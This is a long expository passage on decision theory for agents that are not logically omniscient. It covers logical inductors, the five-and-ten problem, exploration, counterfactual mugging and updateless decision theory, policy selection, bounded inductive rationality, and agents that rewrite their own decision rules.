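With many sentences, the algorithm looks for a list of prices that a particular adjustment leaves unchanged. The adjustment adds the size of the combined order for each sentence to that sentence's price, then cuts the result off at $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists, because the orders vary continuously with the prices. At those prices, for each sentence, the combined trader orders nothing, buys only at $1, or sells only at $0, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to such a fixed point.

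The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If some efficient trader exploited the prices, one of its capped versions would too. That version's weighted gains would grow without limit, while all the others together would lose at most $2. The combined trader would then gain without limit, which step 4 prevents.

### What an agent with such prices learns

Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed many properties of good reasoning for agents that are not logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues build in two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and derive ten others. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property, an efficient trader could exploit them.

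The price of every sentence converges, so an agent may change its mind about 391 many times but not forever. Otherwise, a trader could profit from the swings, as in Demski's argument about credences that never settle. The proof also requires that this trader never hold more than one share. If it bought 10 shares before one rise, 100 before the next and 1,000 before the one after, its possible losses would have no limit and it would not count as exploiting the prices.

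The limiting prices are also coherent. They are $1 for every theorem and $0 for every refutable sentence, and the prices of mutually exclusive sentences add up as probabilities should. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. If its price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, a third for at most 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 altogether and collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

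The consistency of PA is a sentence of this kind for an agent that learns its theorems from PA. By day n, the agent becomes nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But it never becomes certain that PA is consistent. The agent with a margin of self-knowledge had a similar gap in its beliefs, and Garrabrant and colleagues explain that some such gap is unavoidable, because no computable method can both converge to coherent beliefs and become certain of every generalisation whose every instance it confirms.

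A logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. This is more impressive than being right in the limit, which even an agent that ignored each sentence until its proof appeared could achieve. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. Running it on input n proves the claim for that input, but takes 10ⁿ days. The price on day n of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" still approaches $1 as n grows.

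To see why, suppose these prices kept falling to 80 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait for the program to finish, collect $1, and buy a share in a later sentence. It would gain 20 cents each time while risking only 80 cents. The waits become enormous, but the definition of exploitation includes no deadline.

The agent learns relations between sentences in the same way. By day n, its prices for "the program outputs 0", "the program outputs 1" and "the program outputs 2" on input n add up to about $1, even if it doesn't know which is true. The theorem requires only an efficient way to write the sentences down. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

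Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests applying logical induction to programs that read each other's code. The programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem either find a proof about each other or do not, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to "the other program will cooperate" while it was still looking for a proof. This would suit an agent that meets a long series of opponents better than one that meets only one, because the theorem about logical inductors guarantees nothing about any particular sentence.

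### Patterns that look random

Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find, and the very remote digits of π may be one. If no efficient method, even one that uses the agent's own prices, can pick out digits that are 7 more or less often than one time in ten, the price of the claim that a given digit is 7 approaches 10 cents until the agent can calculate that digit. A sensible person who had not done the calculation would likewise give the claim a probability of 10%.

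The prices are also calibrated, in a qualified sense. Consider the sentences in an efficiently listed sequence that cost about 80 cents when the agent first has to price them, and suppose PA proves or disproves each one. If the fraction that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to about 80%.

The qualification matters when sentences are true or false together. Suppose sentences come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each batch is all true or all false depending on its own remote digit of π. An agent that cannot predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. But after a batch of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences it has priced at 50 cents are true, and after the next false batch, nearly all are false. The agent therefore looks badly calibrated on most days, even though its prices are reasonable.

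An agent could also easily fake calibration by adding a few statements it knows to be true to its 80% predictions, which would raise their success rate. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove something stronger. If the frequencies settle, no efficient way of selecting sentences, including selection by price, reveals a lasting bias in either direction. The bias also disappears if the selected sentences are far enough apart for the agent to learn each answer before it prices the next one.

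### Trust in later prices

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so PA can express sentences about them. If the price of the nth sentence on day n is inside or outside a given range by more than a small margin, the agent becomes nearly certain of this on the same day. The margin shrinks towards zero as n grows. For liar-type sentences, such as "my price for this sentence today is below 80 cents", the price approaches the threshold, here 80 cents, and stays so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on.

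The agent's expectations about its own future prices also become accurate. Its price for the nth sentence on day n approaches the average price it expects on any later day it can efficiently name. Once a logical inductor has learned the relevant pattern, it does not expect further thinking to move its prices up or down on average. The agent with the ticket on 391 satisfied the same constraint before each division.

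The strongest result concerns trust. Write φ for a sentence, P_later(φ) for its price on some later day, and E_now for what the agent expects today. Roughly speaking,

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

If the agent supposes that it will later price φ above 95 cents, it now values φ at at least 95 cents on that supposition, even if φ costs only 10 cents today. This means the agent expects its later self to have good reasons for becoming confident.

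Taken literally, this would be false. Let φ be the sentence "my price for this sentence on the later day will be below 50 cents". If the later price is above 50 cents, φ is false, so an agent that supposes this should value φ at zero, not at 50 cents or more.

The actual theorem avoids the contradiction by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual weight w. This weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises in a straight line to 1 as the price goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 after that. For large n, the theorem states that, with an error that shrinks to zero,

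E_now(φ · w) ≥ p · E_now(w),

where φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, and the agent thinks the later price of the awkward sentence is equally likely to be 49.99 or 50.01 cents. A sharp condition would give the 50.01 case full weight, so the left side would be 0, the right side would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the inequality would fail by 0.25. The gradual condition gives that case a weight of 0.001, which reduces the right side to 0.00025. As the agent learns how such sentences work, the later price gets closer to 50 cents and the remaining difference disappears.

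The agent therefore trusts its later prices without having to know exactly what they will be. But the theorem applies only to later prices from the same algorithm, so it gives the agent no reason to trust a different algorithm that it might install instead.

### What the guarantees leave out

All of these results describe what happens as time goes on without end. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if we changed all its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. Early prices can therefore be almost anything, and they need not be coherent. On day 17, the price of "A and B" might be 12 cents while the price of B is 1 cent. Dividing the first by the second would give A a probability of 1,200% given B, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 1.

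No program can calculate in general how long a theorem's price will take to get close to $1 and stay there. Suppose a program could give us, for any sentence and margin, a deadline after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price ever missed a deadline. If the sentence were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its price would settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. But no program can decide this for every sentence of PA, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

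The published algorithm is also extremely slow. To set one day's prices, it tries list after list of fractions and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences that the traders mention. A hundred sentences have more than 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Nobody can compute that theory's predictions, but its basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is common in machine learning. The comparison is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not show that a faster program that only resembles a logical inductor would have the same guarantees.

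These guarantees help the agent offered one ticket on 391 no more than the bare requirement that credences converge. The algorithm also does not choose which calculations to do, so it cannot determine whether trying 17 and 19 is worth the effort. Using these prices to choose actions requires a further theory. The criterion does establish that one program can have all these properties together, which was far from obvious because many of them had seemed to conflict.

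### Recasting the changes as conditioning

A logical inductor changes its prices every day, but its algorithm gives little insight into why a particular price moved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* and leave room for a more principled account of the individual changes. The familiar account would be conditioning, but the ordinary daily changes do not come from conditioning on anything. An agent can still condition a logical inductor on a new axiom, and the resulting prices satisfy the logical induction criterion for the enlarged theory.

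This causes trouble for updateless decision theory, which has an agent choose the response that its earlier beliefs would have recommended. The agent therefore needs early beliefs about what it might later learn. An agent that learns by calculating has no obvious list of possible observations, so Demski proposes to treat its complete list of prices on a given day as the observation. But a sentence that states all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any sentence the agent prices today.

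Sam Eisenstat's unpublished answer, which Demski describes, is called Bayesian logical induction. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not" every day. On any given day, call a sentence small if the inductor really prices it and large if it does not. Changing the prices of large sentences does not affect whether the inductor satisfies the criterion, provided that the number of small sentences grows fast enough. Eisenstat therefore gives the large sentences new probabilities. He first rounds the prices, so that only finitely many price lists are possible each day, and then imposes four rules:

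1. Each small sentence keeps its rounded price.
2. Given that the price list on some later day is L, the probability of any sentence is its price in L.
3. Given the price lists for several later days, the latest one decides.
4. Today's probability of a sentence is the average of its prices in tomorrow's possible lists, each weighted by the probability of that list.

When tomorrow's list turns out to be L, the agent conditions on the sentence "tomorrow's list is L". By the second rule, its new probabilities equal the prices in L, so every price change is a case of conditioning.

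The agent from the earlier example gives "391 is prime" a credence of 0.63 and is about to divide by 7. It might consider two possible price lists for tomorrow. The sentence's price is 0 on the first, which has probability 1/7, and 73 cents on the second, which has probability 6/7. If 7 fails to divide 391, the agent conditions on the second list and its credence rises to 0.73. The standard model rules out this update, but it is possible here because the evidence is a report of the agent's own new prices, and the rules do not require its earlier probabilities to be consistent with all of arithmetic.

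However, these rules are too weak, because the agent could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. The fourth rule then holds trivially, since the average of a single list is that list. But when the agent divides by 7 and its price for "391 is prime" moves from 63 cents to 73, it has to condition on an event it gave probability 0. An ordinary logical inductor would learn from experience that its prices change, so the agent's small beliefs would contradict its large ones. Demski therefore considers the proposal incomplete and looks for further constraints on large sentences. Martín Soto has proposed that an agent that believes a general statement should believe each of its instances at least as strongly, even when the instance is a large sentence. Another possible constraint is that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected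 value of their sum. Demski conjectures that some version of these constraints would let an agent that learns by calculating follow updateless decision theory.

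## How can an agent choose while its beliefs about its own choice are still changing?

An agent that assigns a probability to every sentence also assigns one to "I will take the $5". Before it chooses, it has to work out what would happen if it took each option, including those it will turn down. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to illustrate how badly this can go. In this problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

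If an agent choosing between $5 and $10 is certain it will take the $10, it cannot use conditional probability to value taking the $5, because it would have to divide by the probability of taking the $5, which is 0.

### A proof that the $10 is worthless

Agents that rely on proofs avoid the division but run into a stranger problem. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows both its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out the bill it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

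No such proof seems possible. But let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent can find.
2. The agent then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In classical logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

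The agent's theory can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its conclusion is true, but the $10 is "worthless" only because the agent never takes it. Searching for longer doesn't help, since an agent that stopped early would have taken the $10 by default.

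One repair is for the agent to try short proofs first and act on the first one that gives a value for each bill. In this simple environment the agent then takes the $10, because the proof that works out the real payouts is very short. But if the environment reaches the same payouts by a long and obscure calculation, that proof becomes long too, while a spurious one can still be short.

Another fix is to make the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, since no program can be certain that its hardware works. This makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but they may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The same damage would probably make it behave insanely and do other harm. The agent therefore expects going right to turn out terribly, and it keeps going left for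 a reason that has nothing to do with the paths.

Meulemans and colleagues rely on this kind of uncertainty, and argue that it lets similar agents cooperate without any account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. This is a real advantage, because nobody has a satisfactory account of that. But the example of the two paths applies to these agents as well. An agent that assigns a small probability to going right can meaningfully ask what would happen if it did, but its answer may still not be sensible.

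### Bets that never pay out

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill each day. The agent uses a logical inductor's prices to compare the expected payout given that it takes the $5 with the expected payout given that it takes the $10, and takes the bill with the higher expected payout. The paper shows that for some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the $5 every time, even though logical inductors learn from experience.

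The trouble comes from conditional bets, which are void unless their condition comes true. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10, and bets enough to set both prices. The agent sees those prices and takes the $5. The trader's first bet was accurate and its second is void, so it has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. A better-informed trader cannot profit from the mistake, because its bets on the $10 are void too.

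In a comment on the post, Eisenstat pointed out that an inductor would take the $10 if it assigned probability 1 to each theorem as soon as the theorem was proved, and kept its probabilities consistent with the logic of "and", "or" and "not". But the two bills stand in for harder decisions, where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from past cases. If it never takes an action, it has no past cases of that action to generalise from. Another commenter suggested giving extra money to traders who bet that every action has some chance of happening. Eisenstat replied that the bad trader would still lose nothing, because its bets are void unless the action happens.

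### Trying the other option now and then

The agent can make sure that every action does happen by exploring. Garrabrant's version picks a small number ε and follows these rules:

- If the agent's probability of taking the $5 is below ε, it takes the $5.
- If its probability of taking the $10 is below ε, it takes the $10.
- Otherwise it takes the bill with the higher expected payout.

The agent can never be sure what it will do, because if it becomes nearly certain of one choice, it makes the other. As a result, some bets on each bill pay out, and the trader that undervalues the $10 loses its money. With ε at 1%, the agent learns to take the $10 about 99% of the time. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it might learn that the $10 is worth $10 when it explores but still believe that it is worthless the rest of the time.

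Garrabrant finds two faults in this repair. The obvious one is that the agent deliberately takes some actions it expects to be worse, about ten a day if it makes a thousand decisions a day. This is harmless when the agent is choosing between two bills, but it could be disastrous when the agent is deciding whether to cross a road.

He considers the other fault more serious, which is that taking an action to explore can have different consequences from taking it by choice. Suppose the agent gets the bill it takes, plus $100 times its own probability, just before it acts, of taking the $5. With ε at 1%, the two settled patterns of behaviour compare as follows.

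| What the agent usually takes | Average bill | Bonus | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the $10 | $9.95 | $1 | $10.95 |
| the $5 | $5.05 | $99 | $104.05 |

The agent learns to take the $10. On any given day the bonus is already fixed, so taking the $10 always earns $5 more than taking the $5. The agent never learns from exploration what would happen if it reliably took the $5.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If both are cooperating, an unexpected defection earns the agent 3 instead of 2, because the opponent could not predict it. The agent therefore learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect it, and both end up with 1. Demski and Garrabrant give the human example of someone applying to be a security guard, who might get away with a single random theft, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character would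 not hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.

In 2021 Bell, Linsefors and colleagues found a similar limit in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. When the environment predicts the learner's behavior, a learner that estimates the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all optimal given that the learner follows that policy. Always taking the $5 is not ratifiable, because taking the $10 is better once the bonus is fixed.

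### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Garrabrant's second obstacle is about information that the agent gains by thinking. It is easiest to understand through counterfactual mugging, a problem about an ordinary coin. A predictor that is never wrong about the agent tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

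Let q be the probability of heads, and so of being asked. A policy of paying when asked has an expected value of

−10q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 110q,

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Paying is better if q is below 10/11, or about 0.91. Before the toss q is 1/2, and the policy is worth $45. After the agent has seen heads q is 1, and paying is worth −$10. Causal and evidential decision theory both use the second figure and refuse, as Demski notes, although an agent that follows either would gladly have signed a contract to pay before the toss.

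Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, uses the first figure because it evaluates choices using the agent's earlier beliefs. The agent still looks at the coin and would respond differently to tails, but it does not recalculate how much each outcome matters, so it pays.

Many people find paying perverse, since the agent gives up $10 knowing it will get nothing back. A defender of refusal can also deny that refusing is inconsistent, because an agent that foresees it will refuse, and plans accordingly, never abandons a plan. Dai replies that such an agent, if it could rewrite itself before the toss, would turn itself into one that pays. The dispute is about whether to judge a choice by what the agent knows when it acts or by what it knew when it could still have settled on a policy.

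Similar choices come up whenever someone has a secret. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she always shows low cards and hides high ones, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on high cards and nothing on low ones, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. But once she holds a low card, showing it would save her the 25 cents. To get the better average she has to hide it anyway, because hiding low cards reduces her loss when she draws a high one.

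In Garrabrant's example, the agent again chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and has worked out a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that a much more powerful predictor does not yet know. If b is 1, the agent also gets $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that it would take the $5 if b were 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1, which averages (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50. An agent that acts on what it knows takes the $10 in both cases and averages $10. It cannot learn the better policy by exploring, because taking the $5 does bring less when b is 0, and nothing it does when b is 1 changes what it would have done if b were 0.

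### When the coin is a digit of π

UDT solves this if the agent can return to the beliefs it had before it knew b. If the agent learned b by calculation, it is unclear what returning to those beliefs would mean. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Vladimir Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. The predictor asks for money if the digit is even, and the digit is 8.

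Nesov's predictor would decide whether to pay out in the other case by running the agent's program with the result of the digit calculation changed. Dai objected that this has no clear meaning in general. If the predictor used the number 0 in place of the digit, it would have to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd, and the answer would depend on how the predictor chose to edit the agent's code. The objection no longer applies if the predictor only works out what the agent would do if somebody told it that the digit was even, because the predictor can then run the program on that message.

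The main argument for paying is about successors, the programs an agent writes to act for it later. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an agent that cannot compute the millionth digit of π has to write a program that will face the mugging with plenty of computing power. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked. At the stakes above, writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even, so an agent that would take this bet should write such a program. If the agent would refuse to pay after computing the digit itself, it has a reason to replace its own decision rule.

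The argument assumes that the agent knows which odds to use. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* considers the first digit of a tower of five 2s, which equals 2^65,536 and begins with a 2. The predictor asks for $10 if the digit is even and pays $9 if it is odd. If even and odd digits are equally likely, a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But the first digits of such large numbers tend to follow Benford's law, which makes small digits more common and gives an even digit a probability of 39.11%. At those odds, the policy gains about $1.57 on average. The agent already knows the digit is 2, so it can use either set of odds only by setting aside some of what it knows, and no evidence about the number can determine how much to set aside.

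An agent that learns by calculating cannot settle this by going back to its earliest beliefs, because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. If its first price for "the 10,000th digit is even" happened to be 95 cents, the agent would refuse to pay, since that is above 10/11. If its first price for "2 is even" was 50 cents, it would pay $10 for the sake of a world in which 2 is odd.

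Even a coherent prior can lead to bad choices if it is broad enough to learn from. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski imagines a prior that assigns a 50% chance to waking up in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on the latest information. An agent on Earth with this prior refuses to pay the mugger because that policy would be rewarded in the lizard world, even though the agent now knows the lizards do not exist. He also imagines a mugger who comes back every week and always uses the same digit of π. UDT repeats the same calculation each time, so the agent pays every week forever.

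Demski considers requiring agents to learn eventually. At each time t, the agent would apply UDT with the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time would advance without limit. The agent would then eventually stop paying for any one digit, but could go on paying for new ones. A critic can reply that UDT gives up money only when its prior provides a good reason, and that any agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself in advance so that it won't update. Demski responds that a reason provided by a bad prior is not a good reason. He does not insist on the requirement as a rule of rationality, but it shows that the textbook treatment of the mugging assumes the agent has a prior that exactly fits the problem and no other worlds to worry about.

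### Letting early beliefs choose how to use later ones

Demski had earlier proposed a compromise between the earliest beliefs and the latest, which began as an attempt to fix exploration. In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), he notes that an agent has to explore unpredictably to learn anything, but has to act predictably to find out how others respond to a reliable habit. It can do both if its exploration is unpredictable to a logical inductor that has run for only a short time, but predictable to anyone who computes for longer.

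In the resulting method, called policy selection, the agent decides in two steps:

1. It runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses those prices to choose a policy, a short program that turns any later list of prices into an action.
2. It runs the inductor for much longer, gives the later prices to the policy, and does what the policy outputs.

In the mugging with the 10,000th digit, the agent prices "even" at about 50 cents if the early stage is too short to compute the digit. "Pay if asked" is then worth about $45 and "refuse if asked" is worth nothing, so the agent adopts the first policy. Later it computes the digit, which is 8, and pays. Its later thinking is still useful, because for most decisions the best policy is to take whichever action is worth most at the later prices.

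*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) applies the method to several puzzles. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns what the $10 is worth by exploring policies. In the problem with the $100 bonus, the later prices that set the bonus already reflect the policy, so when the agent tries a policy of taking the $5, it also receives the bonus and learns to keep that policy. The method also works against a predictor with less computing time than the agent. An agent that used all its knowledge would compute the prediction and then ignore it, and a good predictor would expect this. If the agent instead chooses its policy at an early stage, short enough for the predictor to reproduce, it can choose one that the predictor will reward.

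The early stage can consider only a limited number of policies. Demski lengthens the list slowly because the highest of many rough estimates is usually an overestimate.

Demski also calls the method a "dirty trick". Its success depends on how long the early stage runs. The stage must be long enough for the agent's beliefs to become sensible, but short enough to leave out facts the agent would do better not to act on. A shorter early stage lets the agent pay on easier digits, but it also means trusting cruder beliefs and waiting longer for good policies. Demski offers no principle for choosing the length. Adding a still earlier stage to choose it raises the same question again, since some stage has to come first, and he worries about "losing everything to the madness of the early stages".

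In one problem, no length for the early stage works. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it to explore, but leaves it alone if the agent crosses by choice. Suppose the agent has proved the statement B, "if I cross, the bridge blows up". Its prices then make crossing look bad, so it would cross only to explore, and the bridge would blow up. So if B has a proof, B is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove B. According to Demski's sketch of the argument, a short early stage only delays the discovery of this proof. After finding it, the agent crosses only to explore, and each explosion seems to confirm B.

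Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the difficulty is more basic than the choice of method, because an agent must decide for each piece of information whether to let its actions depend on it. If they do, the agent can respond well to what it learns, but others may exploit the way it responds. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, since it can learn a fact and then react as its past self would have wished. Soto agrees but replies that the past self still has to decide which reactions to allow, and that agents with different priors will decide differently.

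In a game of Chicken, suppose a player who pushes ahead while the other yields gets 3, and the one who yields gets 1. If both push ahead, each loses 10. A player who waits to see what the other does will yield to anyone who has already committed to pushing ahead, and so can expect 1. A player whose prior gives a 90% chance that the other will yield expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 from committing first. If both players have this prior and neither thinks further, both commit and each loses 10. UDT does not prevent this, because under it each player acts on its prior.

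A commenter on Soto's post proposed that an agent act on everything it learns by calculating but stay updateless about what it observes. This agent would pay in a mugging that depends on a coin and refuse in one that depends on a digit. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would need no early stage for mathematics. Soto doubts that the distinction between calculation and observation is sharp, and points out that other agents may not respect it. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose some money. The loss seems acceptable if muggings that depend on digits are rare, but the argument about successors still applies, because before doing the calculation the agent would prefer to become one that pays.

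In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai is unsure whether UDT is even on the right track. Demski has since given these questions a lower priority. His research mentor profile at MATS, *Abram Demski*, describes a newer project on when one logical inductor that updates in the ordinary way should trust another.

### An agent that tests promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not choose, which avoids the question of what they would have brought.

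The agent has rivals, which Oesterheld and colleagues call hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards, over the first T rounds, has no limit above zero as T grows.
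- It has a reason for its rejections. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also test that hypothesis by taking the recommended option in some rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of the rewards minus the promises in those test rounds, must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

Suppose an agent takes the $5 in every round except when it is testing a hypothesis. With the $10 scaled to a reward of 1, the $5 is worth 0.5, and the agent always estimates 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises 1. Because the agent rejects this hypothesis in every round, it has to test it, and each test pays exactly what was promised. The hypothesis's record stays at zero, so the agent has no reason to go on rejecting it. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds, and the ban on overestimating then forces it to take the $10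 almost all the time. A hypothesis is judged only by rounds in which the agent follows its recommendation, so it cannot protect a false belief about the $10 the way a trader could, with bets that never paid out.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that keep collecting less than they bid run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n, so that even one that has failed eventually gets another chance. The total allowance per round shrinks as n grows, which keeps the agent's average overestimation falling towards zero.

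The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If it used no more time than they do, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

The central guarantee concerns options with a known minimum. Suppose that in each round t the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least L_t whenever the agent takes it, and that L_t is also easy to compute. Then, with a shortfall that shrinks to zero as T grows,

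(r₁ + … + r_T)/T ≥ (L₁ + … + L_T)/T,

where r_t is the reward in round t. The proof repeats the argument about the $10. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises L_t never breaks its word, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. In the long run, then, nobody can extract money from an agent that could have walked away with a sure amount.

A similar theorem covers options that only look random. For example, one option's reward is the next in a series of distant binary digits of π, each 0 or 1, and the other's is a stated amount. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when the stated amount is below 0.5 and the stated amount when it is above 0.5. Standard decision theory would only prescribe calculating the digit.

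The definition also works where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew the value of both options would always prefer the one it was not going to choose. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that B gives 0 whenever it chooses B, and settles on A.

Researchers who study learning often judge an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it got and the reward the best option would have given. The agent that settles on A does badly by this standard, because B would have given it 1 every time. An agent can keep its regret low by choosing at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that low regret can be a poor goal. Suppose an agent takes option C with probability p, C gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and D gives p/4 more than C. The agent's regret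 is then p²/4. An agent that never takes C has the lowest regret but gets only 1/4, while one that always takes C has the highest regret and gets 3/4.

When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, the theory guarantees only that each will average at least 1 in the long run, which it could get by always defecting. They can learn to cooperate almost all the time and average nearly 2, but they can also learn many other patterns in which both average more than 1. Which pattern they reach depends on how they were built.

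The definition doesn't guarantee a good choice in any particular round. An agent that always estimates 1 and takes the $10, except in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it takes the $5, meets both conditions. It never stops making these mistakes, but they become so rare that their effect on the average shrinks to zero. The definition also doesn't limit how long learning takes. Suppose that the first nine hypotheses all recommend the $5 and promise 0.5, and that only the tenth recommends the $10. With the allowance given above, the tenth needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid them. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that no theory could specify how an agent should best use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds it should offer on a single unproved conjecture.

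Testing hypotheses also brings back some of the risk of exploration. The agent must test a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 just like any other, even if following it leads to ruin, and the theory assumes that another round always follows.

The agent also considers only the reward in the current round, so it does not learn to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose it faced the mugging repeatedly and always paid. After tails it would receive $100, so it would have to estimate $100. After heads, a hypothesis that recommended refusing and predicted no loss would pass every test, so the agent would have to estimate at least $0. But it would lose $10 in each of those rounds, so its estimates would be too high on average. The definition forbids this, so the agent cannot always pay, even though before each toss it would expect to gain $45 from being an agent that pays.

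## When does an agent have no reason to rewrite itself?

An agent may prefer, before the coin is tossed, to be one that pays the mugger, yet refuse to pay once the coin lands heads. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss. A causal decision theorist who is about to face a copy of itself has the same kind of reason. An agent that notices its rule does badly can switch to a better one, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that the switch would not go far enough.

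### Advice that depends on the date

Soares and Fallenstein give the agent two chances to rewrite itself. At time 1 it may change its rule, at time 2 somebody copies it, at time 3 each copy may change its rule, and at time 4 the copies play the prisoner's dilemma.

At time 1, causal decision theory recommends becoming a cooperator, because the agent's copy will then be a cooperator too. At time 3, it recommends against this change, because the agent can no longer affect the copy. The agent has the same goals at both times, so the recommendations differ only because of when they are calculated.

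LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the same dependence in counterfactual mugging. An agent that follows causal decision theory will promise to pay if it gets the chance before the predictor scans it. After the scan, it will refuse to promise, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal decision theorist that could adopt any rule at time t would adopt one that chooses, from then on, whatever causal reasoning carried out at time t would have recommended. The new rule handles copies and predictions made after time t very well, but it handles earlier ones as badly as the old rule did.

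Their example of the second kind is "retro blackmail". A researcher steals the original source code of a wealthy program. He can release a virus that will cost the program and himself $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. After the theft, but before he decides, the program can rewrite itself so that it would never pay. The researcher knows this and uses the stolen code to predict whether the program will do so.

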